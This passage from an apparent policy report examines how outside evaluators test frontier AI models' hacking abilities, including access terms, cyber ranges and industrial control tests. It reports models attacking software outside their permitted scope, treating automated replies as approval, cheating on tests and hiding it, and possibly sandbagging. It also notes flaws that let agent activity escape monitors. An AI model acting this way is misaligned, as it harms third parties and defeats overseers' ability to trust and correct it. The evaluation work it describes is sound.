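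Testing only the final version would avoid this problem, but it would leave little time to act on a bad result and could miss behaviour that appeared earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and OpenAI later took it on. The incident is still a fair example, because the model attacked a real company before anyone outside had a final version to test.

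A practical compromise is to run the long tests on an early checkpoint and then a small, fixed set of the same tasks on the release version. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should repeat the full test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance on which changes trigger a new review, such as a large gain in ability or wider access to tools. The evaluator would still rely on the developer to report these changes.

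A report should identify the exact checkpoint, the test dates, the safeguards that were on, the tools the model had and the number of attempts. It should also list any changes between the tested version and the released one, and say which tests the evaluator repeated. The developer has to supply the list of changes, because an evaluator whose access has ended cannot know what changed afterward. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 comes closer to this standard than either OpenAI's or Irregular's account of the Astra tests.

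### The security risks of giving access

Developers have good reasons to be careful, and Hurel and colleagues set out seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone tampers with the model, perhaps by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
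- **Jailbreaks:** someone gets past the safeguards.
- **Accidental exposure:** someone leaks sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the test ends, and an attacker uses it.

Any of these can lead to what the paper calls weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm. One well-known leak occurred in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that not all of their examples come from third-party evaluations and that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

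The paper then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The ability to change a model's internals is rated worst overall, with high ratings for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and persistence. The ability to read the internals is rated high for theft and accidental exposure. The ability to send requests and read answers is rated high only for jailbreaks. The ratings are expert judgements, and the paper calls them indicative.

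The high rating for jailbreaks is a poor measure of the danger that evaluators add, because every customer will be able to send the model requests after launch. Customers will not have a "helpful-only" version, which lacks safeguards, but the ratings do not treat access to one as a separate category. This is a serious omission for cyber risk, because someone who steals the password to a helpful-only model can start using it to attack utilities without needing a jailbreak or the weights.

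Most of the proposed solutions are standard in security work. Developers can issue hardware login keys, set credentials to expire automatically, and keep weights in protected computing environments that prevent anyone from exporting them. Developers and evaluators can also agree on staff screening, session logs, data destruction after the test, and a deadline for reporting a dangerous ability to the developer. In return, evaluators might get legal protection for good-faith research. Hurel and colleagues also want the field to agree on common terms for access, set shared security standards, and collect incident data to correct the ratings.

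Several of these measures take little effort and would help secure every kind of access. A developer that has not yet set evaluators' accounts to expire has a weak case for refusing evaluators access on security grounds.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers can also protect sensitive material by having evaluators work inside the company. In their September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's live systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. The evaluators would work on company laptops under company security, so the developer would not have to send its most sensitive files over the internet.

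Working on live systems can also reveal flaws that a copy might not have. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting could cause the company to mislabel its agents' activity, making monitors much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left the work of subagents, helpers that an AI agent starts, entirely unmonitored. Anthropic fixed this bug in under 24 hours.

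Charnock and colleagues point to older industries that have resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant. A federal bank regulator keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a federal meat inspector is present. These precedents show that companies can host inspectors for years and still protect their secrets. They are less helpful on independence, because those inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to enter, while AI evaluators need the company's invitation.

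The arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. Their reports may also end up in court, as when a federal judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers have to provide staff, equipment and supervision, while evaluators may have to pull people away from pre-release tests, which are already short-staffed. People who share an office for months may become reluctant to criticise each other. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each new team would have to learn the systems from scratch.

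Charnock and colleagues think the benefits substantially outweigh these drawbacks. They recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to raise serious concerns with the company's board. Their argument is mainly about the risks of AI agents working inside the developer, such as agents that evade monitoring or escape from a test.

For infrastructure, embedded evaluators would be most useful for checking what outside testers cannot see, such as whether the release version matches the tested one and whether account monitoring would catch a customer attacking a utility. The paper also mentions on-site testing of dangerous abilities, including hacking, as a possible extension, which seems a good way to handle a model without safeguards.

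### What has followed the September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Sam Altman then promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

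Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, even this access falls short of white-box access as Hurel and colleagues define it.

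Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Its solution is to let evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. It is developing three tiers of evaluators, with publication rights that vary by tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information, and METR is in the highest tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture as an evaluator and says Anthropic is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

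OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would provide checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

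Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

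Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and the work itself but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

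That verdict is fair, because an employee who needed permission to talk to most colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. Transluce may still learn a lot in six weeks, because its question is narrow. But none of OpenAI's four announced assignments tests hacking ability, so a power grid operator should not expect them to show how dangerous the next model would be if an attacker used it.

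### How much access is justified

Developers resist wider access mainly because they fear theft, the loss of trade secrets and delay. They worry most about theft of the model's weights, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Evaluators can respond by offering to work on site, on the company's machines. They can also run most hacking tests without the weights, so a disagreement over weights need not delay the rest of the assessment.

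Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety information. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Knowing how a developer trained its model to hack may help a competitor, and may also help an evaluator judge what the next version will do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could accept a waiting period before joining a competitor, which could make them less of a risk than employees who can move to one immediately. Much of what a report needs, such as the names of the checkpoint and safeguards and the number of attempts, would tell a competitor very little.

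Evaluators can limit delay by testing early checkpoints while training continues, and developers can provide those checkpoints cheaply through the kind of interface customers use. The final rerun still takes perhaps a few days of the launch schedule. Missed problems also cause delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and came at great cost.

The two sides also differ on the default. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, while Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant any relevant request unless they can give a specific reason to refuse. The forum's rule suits weights and training methods, where a leak would do lasting damage, but it works badly for logs and conversations with staff, because an evaluator often cannot tell what is necessary until something unexpected turns up. An evaluator preparing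 to test attacks on a water utility should first ask for a version of the model without safeguards, full logs and enough computing power for hundreds of attempts, and request the weights only if nobody can explain a result without them.

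## How third parties measure hacking ability

Tests of a model's hacking ability range from written questions to attacks on a simulated company network. Evaluators usually combine several kinds, because the quick tests leave out most of an attacker's work and the realistic ones are too slow to run in large numbers.

### Questions and puzzles

The simplest test is a set of questions with known answers. The evaluator compares the model's score with that of human specialists. UK AISI has done this in chemistry and biology, where people with PhDs or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. AISI reports that frontier models have since far surpassed the biologists. It also warns that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in a laboratory as a PhD researcher, so it tests practical skills such as troubleshooting separately.

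A model can know about hacking without being able to do it. For example, it might know which commands a pump controller accepts but be unable to reach the controller, or to recover when the connection drops. A low score on a question set is therefore good evidence that a model lacks the basics, but a high score is only weak evidence that it can carry out an attack.

A hacking puzzle, or "capture the flag" exercise, tests whether a model can retrieve a short piece of text, the flag, that the evaluator has hidden on a computer with a planted weakness. AISI has 96 self-contained tasks that test individual hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 it uses for comparisons with older models. Of those 70, 18 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three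 to ten years in the field, and eight an expert with more than ten years.

Models have progressed through these levels quickly. Success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports.

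A hacking puzzle is guaranteed to have a way in, and the work stops when the model finds the flag, whereas a real intruder may find no way in and has to carry what they learn from one machine to the next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only separate tasks underestimates the operational risk. For a model with this weakness, such testing seems more likely to overestimate the risk, because the puzzle scores don't reflect those failures.

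Scores for separate skills are still useful for finding gaps in a model's abilities. In Irregular's short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. An attacker needs this skill against any organisation with a security team, and most of the more realistic tests don't measure it.

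### Finding flaws in real code

An evaluator can also ask the model to find flaws that nobody planted in software people use, as Irregular's FrontierCyber does. XBOW, an offensive security firm, had ten experts test Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

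When a model searches real code for flaws, evaluators can count the flaws it reports, but they can count the ones it missed only if someone has already found them. These known flaws may appear in public advisories that the model read during training. Experts also have to check each new flaw the model reports, because a model can overrate a flaw's severity, as Mythos Preview often did in Anthropic's open-source scan.

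For two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, and AISI says they found and fixed several real issues. A utility with early access would do much the same. The people who run a system are well placed to judge whether a reported flaw matters, but each repair changes the system that the next model is tested on.

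Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. A weakness in a utility's industrial gateway helps an intruder only if they can reach the gateway and know what to do after breaking in.

### "The Last Ones"

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. The model starts with access to the network, much as the Monterrey attacker did once inside the utility's office systems. It must then complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

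AISI counts how many of the 32 steps the model completes in each attempt and averages the count across attempts. It also groups the steps into nine milestones and plots progress against the number of tokens the model has used, up to a limit of 100 million per attempt. A model solves the range only by completing all 32 steps.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to solve the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in three of ten. The newer Mythos checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower".

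Averages can hide how a model improved. The first Mythos checkpoint completed roughly 220 steps across ten runs, and 96 of those steps came from three complete runs. Its seven failed runs averaged only about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6. Much of its lead over Opus 4.6 therefore came from the three runs that got past whatever had stopped the others.

A step count also doesn't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a stall could mean the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot carry out a long plan. Because the steps form a chain, a model stuck at step 12 gets no credit for skills it would need at step 25. An evaluator could test those skills by starting some runs at later steps.

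AISI notes that, unlike a real company's network, the range has no defenders and lacks common defensive tools, and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had gained access to the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly argues that hacking tests must go beyond puzzles and passive targets to include active defenders.

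### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The goal is to gain administrator control of the research systems, and unlike "The Last Ones", the range has no planted route to it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

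AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve a particular cybersecurity simulation, but on 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, with the other cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

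The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before its release. Twelve runs of the median length would take well over 100 hours in total, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days.

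A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The models still had no passwords and had to defeat the hardened systems inside. The result is therefore strong evidence about what these models can do within a network, but weak evidence about whether they can get into one. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately.

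AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off and without an internet connection. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no cloud services or ordinary users, which most companies have.

The simulation's most important omission is probably security staff. Fifteen hours is long enough for a good security team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. A water utility with two technicians may have nobody watching overnight, so the simulation is less unrealistic for that utility than for a bank.

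Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

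### What ten attempts can establish

It is tempting to read three successes in ten as a 30% success rate and six in ten as double that. But a model with a true rate of 30% will sometimes succeed once in ten attempts and sometimes five times. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

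(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, this gives about 36% plus or minus 25 points, or 11% to 60%.

| Range | Model | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
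| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap a lot, but there could still be a real difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the checkpoints were equally good and solved the range nine times between them, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The runs on "The Last Ones" are therefore not enough to show that the newer checkpoint is better, though it may well be, especially since it also completed "Cooling Tower".

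An evaluator would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 42 runs would cost around $3,600, which a government institute can afford. Newer models may cost more, and the evaluator also needs enough time and enough copies of the range.

Small samples are more useful for showing that a model can do a task than for showing that it can't. One complete success, achieved without cheating, proves that it can. An attacker who can keep trying also doesn't need a reliable model. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or just under 3%, so the attacker has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

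Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the range, but it may still be able to solve it. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so the upper limit on Opus 4.6's success rate is 26% at 95% confidence. An assessor who writes "the model could not complete the attack" after ten attempts should also give that limit.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent. RAND observed one AI model using the progress another model had already made in breaking into a system, so an evaluator has to restore the range completely between runs. In a real attack, later attempts may be less likely to succeed because a failed first attempt can alert the victim. The 97% figure applies to a target where nobody notices the failed attempts.

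The intervals also apply only to one network. A hundred runs on "The Last Ones" would give a precise success rate for that range, but wouldn't show how well the model would do against another company's network. Evaluators learn more about that by building a second range than by running more tests on the first.

### How quickly ability is growing

AISI has only a few ranges, so it uses its larger set of short tasks to estimate trends. It rates each task by how long a human expert would need, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task and calculates the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

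AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and to more than an hour and a half at the second. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

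AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it does not depend on one unusual release. The evidence from long tasks is weaker, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not say by how much. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the tests could not show where either model would start to fail. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were part of a new, faster trend or a one-time jump.

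Testing every model on the same tasks also shows how long defenders have before attackers can use similar abilities without safeguards. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the ranges as one released seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. Haigh expects open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

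### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Range tests measure a model's ability to attack when the evaluator has told it to and given it permission. For example, the instructions for one task in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a public benchmark, state that every action in the environment is authorised. To test tendency instead, an evaluator gives the model a permitted job with limits and counts how often the model exceeds them.

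AISI ran a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported the results in September 2026. It gave models a security-testing job in a simulated environment and watched for attacks on software outside the permitted targets. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which compromises software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The test touched no real systems, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block such activity, were off.

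The 29.2% is a rate of unrequested behaviour under those conditions. It does not measure how likely Astra would be to succeed if asked to attack, or how often it would attack outsiders in ordinary use with its filters on. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

The simulation's automated replies may also have raised the rate. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, which suggests that the rate would be lower under close supervision. But companies also run agents unattended, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the work to listed local systems.

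GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack, but that could mean either that it stayed within its limits or that it tried and lacked the skill. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

A model can also get better at refusing harmful requests but worse at staying within its instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. Those tests measure whether someone trying to misuse Astra can get its help. AISI's test is more relevant to a utility that uses Astra legitimately, since an agent assigned to check the billing system could enter a supplier's software without anyone asking it to.

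### How much effort the evaluator makes

Most hacking scores are minimum estimates of a model's ability, because better elicitation might have raised them. The token limit alone can change the result. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of AISI's longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, but solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. On "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

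Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. *AgentCyberRange* reports results for each pairing of a model and an agent program, and records the version of both. It ran GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex but Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a difference between their scores could come from the harness. AISI used a simple harness for its trend estimates and acknowledges that better tools would raise the scores. It also acknowledges that a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have helped on Zero Energy.

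An evaluator has to choose between measuring trends and finding the limit of a model's ability. Comparing models over several years requires testing each one with the same modest budget and tools. Judging whether a new model is safe to release requires the strongest effort the evaluator can make to bring out its abilities. AISI needs both kinds of measurement, and a report that gives only the score from the modest budget will make a model look safer than it is.

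Refusals can lower a score too. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined AISI's tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software. AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

### When a test becomes too easy

AISI's short tasks, like CyBench, no longer separate the best models. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were also nearly completing "The Last Ones", with Sol slightly ahead, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

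Sol failed Zero Energy, but both Astra versions passed the first time they were tested on it, so AISI can now distinguish the strongest models on this range only by time and cost. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, said the institute had expected the range to last "a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a range takes five months to build and a new model can solve it in days, AISI will need to start building the next range before it uses the current one. Adding security staff who respond to intrusions would make the test harder and also measure how well models evade defenders, which current ranges don't test.

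Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* recommends long scenarios along with harder individual tasks. Irregular sells such evaluations, but AISI's results support the recommendation.

### Cheating and test awareness

Scores can also be too high because models cheat. AISI counts it as cheating when a model reaches the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 over 475 runs each, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Some models searched the web for answers, and a puzzle score obtained that way would not be evidence of hacking skill.

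AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so evaluators have to check the logs of successful runs. Automatic scoring can also reject some shortcuts. For example, *AgentCyberRange* gives no credit for a marker that a model places through the software hosting the simulation, since a real attacker would have no such route. A model that breaks out of a test may be very good at hacking, but the evaluator should not count the breakout as success at the assigned attack.

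Test awareness is harder to correct for because it can push results either way. A model may deliberately underperform in an ability test. In a test of tendency, it might behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it believes the victims are not real. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra finding. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI still considered it possible that Astra would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

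In its card for Astra, OpenAI tracks a related problem, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored. OpenAI also looks for cases in which the model acts on that reasoning and undermines the result. It can count only the cases in which the model writes the reasoning down. An evaluator can get some further evidence by making the simulation more realistic and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If Astra attacked less often in a more convincing simulation, the 29.2% would probably overstate the danger to real companies. If the rate stayed the same, it would be less plausible that Astra attacked because it knew it was in a simulation.

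## Tests on industrial control systems and their software

AISI's corporate ranges end when the model controls a company's computers. Someone attacking a waterworks also has to use those computers to operate the machinery in a harmful way. Only a few published tests cover this part of an attack, and several come from companies that sell industrial security.

### What an industrial test has to add

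The model needs industrial devices to communicate with. Controllers exchange readings and commands through their own protocols. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* lists four used in an industrial hacking contest organised by Dragos: Modbus, DNP3, IEC 61850 and OPC UA. Many devices accept a command without checking who sent it, so a model that knows the protocol may not need to find a software flaw.

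The test network also needs the layers that separate a plant from its offices. *ICSrange* (2019), a design for a simulated industrial network, includes office servers, a buffer zone, an intermediate network, and a SCADA system, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant.

A test that covers only the controllers leaves out the physical process, such as the flow of water through treatment tanks. Damaging that process takes engineering knowledge, which, in Help Net Security's view, most attackers lack. Evaluators can test some of this knowledge with questions. In 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute tested several models on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports that the models did poorly, with GPT-5 scoring best. Those models are now old, and questions cannot show whether a model would notice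 its mistake when a valve moves and the pressure stays the same.

The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) gave hacking teams access to water and power testbeds for a 2025 contest. SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) assigns one water tank to homes and others to cooling, sanitation and industry. An evaluator could give an AI model access to a similar plant, physical or simulated, and record whether the residential tank ran dry.

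The test plant also needs its safety equipment. If a model pushes the chlorine dose past its limit, an independent safety system might stop the pump before any harm occurs, and a test without that system would wrongly count the attempt as a success. Evaluators should therefore report how long the water was outside its chlorine limits, whether the safety system acted, and how long operators took to restore normal service. Reporting that the model gained control of the SCADA server is useful for assessing the network, but it doesn't establish the physical effects.

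Attackers can also do harm by falsifying information. *A Review of Cyber-Ranges and Test-Beds* (2020) lists fake alarms, altered readings and incorrect data in a plant's records among the attacks researchers run on industrial testbeds. An extreme case is fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that did not act on any machinery. According to Help Net Security, it corrupted the results of engineering simulations relevant to nuclear weapons without the engineers seeing any sign of a problem. A test scored only on how equipment moves would miss this kind of attack.

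Evaluators have few real attacks on which to base their tests. Waterfall Security Solutions, a security vendor, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

### AISI's Cooling Tower range

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it has seven steps, far fewer than the range "The Last Ones". Cooling Tower was still harder for Claude Mythos Preview, and the first checkpoint that AISI tested solved only "The Last Ones".

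The model got stuck on the range's IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at industrial attacks. Its failure was good evidence that it could not complete the whole attack under those conditions, but did not show what it would have done at the controllers. An attacker who already had a contractor's login to the control network could have skipped the IT sections.

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but by May a newer checkpoint had completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI pointed out that its estimates can change as much with a later version of the same model as with a new release.

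AISI's announcements give the number of completed attacks but do not measure physical damage. Like the corporate range, Cooling Tower had no active defenders. The three successes therefore show that a model can get from IT systems to an industrial target when nobody is trying to stop it. They are weaker evidence that it could damage a real cooling system, whose operators might notice a rising temperature and take manual control.

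### Booz Allen's tests on real equipment

In October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm and defence contractor, published tests on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory with hundreds of devices, including controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading developers and did not name them, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The models received the network boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

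Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that frontier AI models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set in tests on operational technology (OT). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found a robotic arm, gained administrator control and moved it.

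In the SCADA test, the model recovered from a mistake. It first changed the wrong version of the operators' display, which had no effect on the control room's screens, then found the version in use and changed that instead. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller it had identified. Anyone who took over the gateway could reach all of them at once. The model wrote that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie", but it was inferring what the access would allow. It did not deceive a real operator about a running process.

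Firewalls and network separation slowed the models or blocked particular actions, but the models often found another route. One controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a setting that reserved control for someone at the machine prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. That setting should interest small utilities because it requires no new software.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. The result is therefore more relevant to ordinary plants, where such weaknesses are common, than to well-protected ones. Results were more modest on a harder task, in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on a known software flaw from one industrial controller to another device. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they concluded that major obstacles remained before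 a model could repeat this without human guidance.

Eight objectives out of eight is also not a success rate, since it leaves out any failed runs along the way. Booz Allen's models needed human approval before exploiting a flaw or causing any physical effect, so the tests were not fully autonomous. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* adds that the company chose its own objectives and environment and that nobody has independently replicated the results. Booz Allen also sells a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Still, the arm did move, and industrial tests need to record outcomes of that kind.

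### A national laboratory's water plant

The US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has used Claude to attack a model water treatment plant that it operates for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The purpose was defensive. When an attack hits one utility, others often receive only a written description, and their engineers have to rebuild the attack before they can check whether their own defences would stop it.

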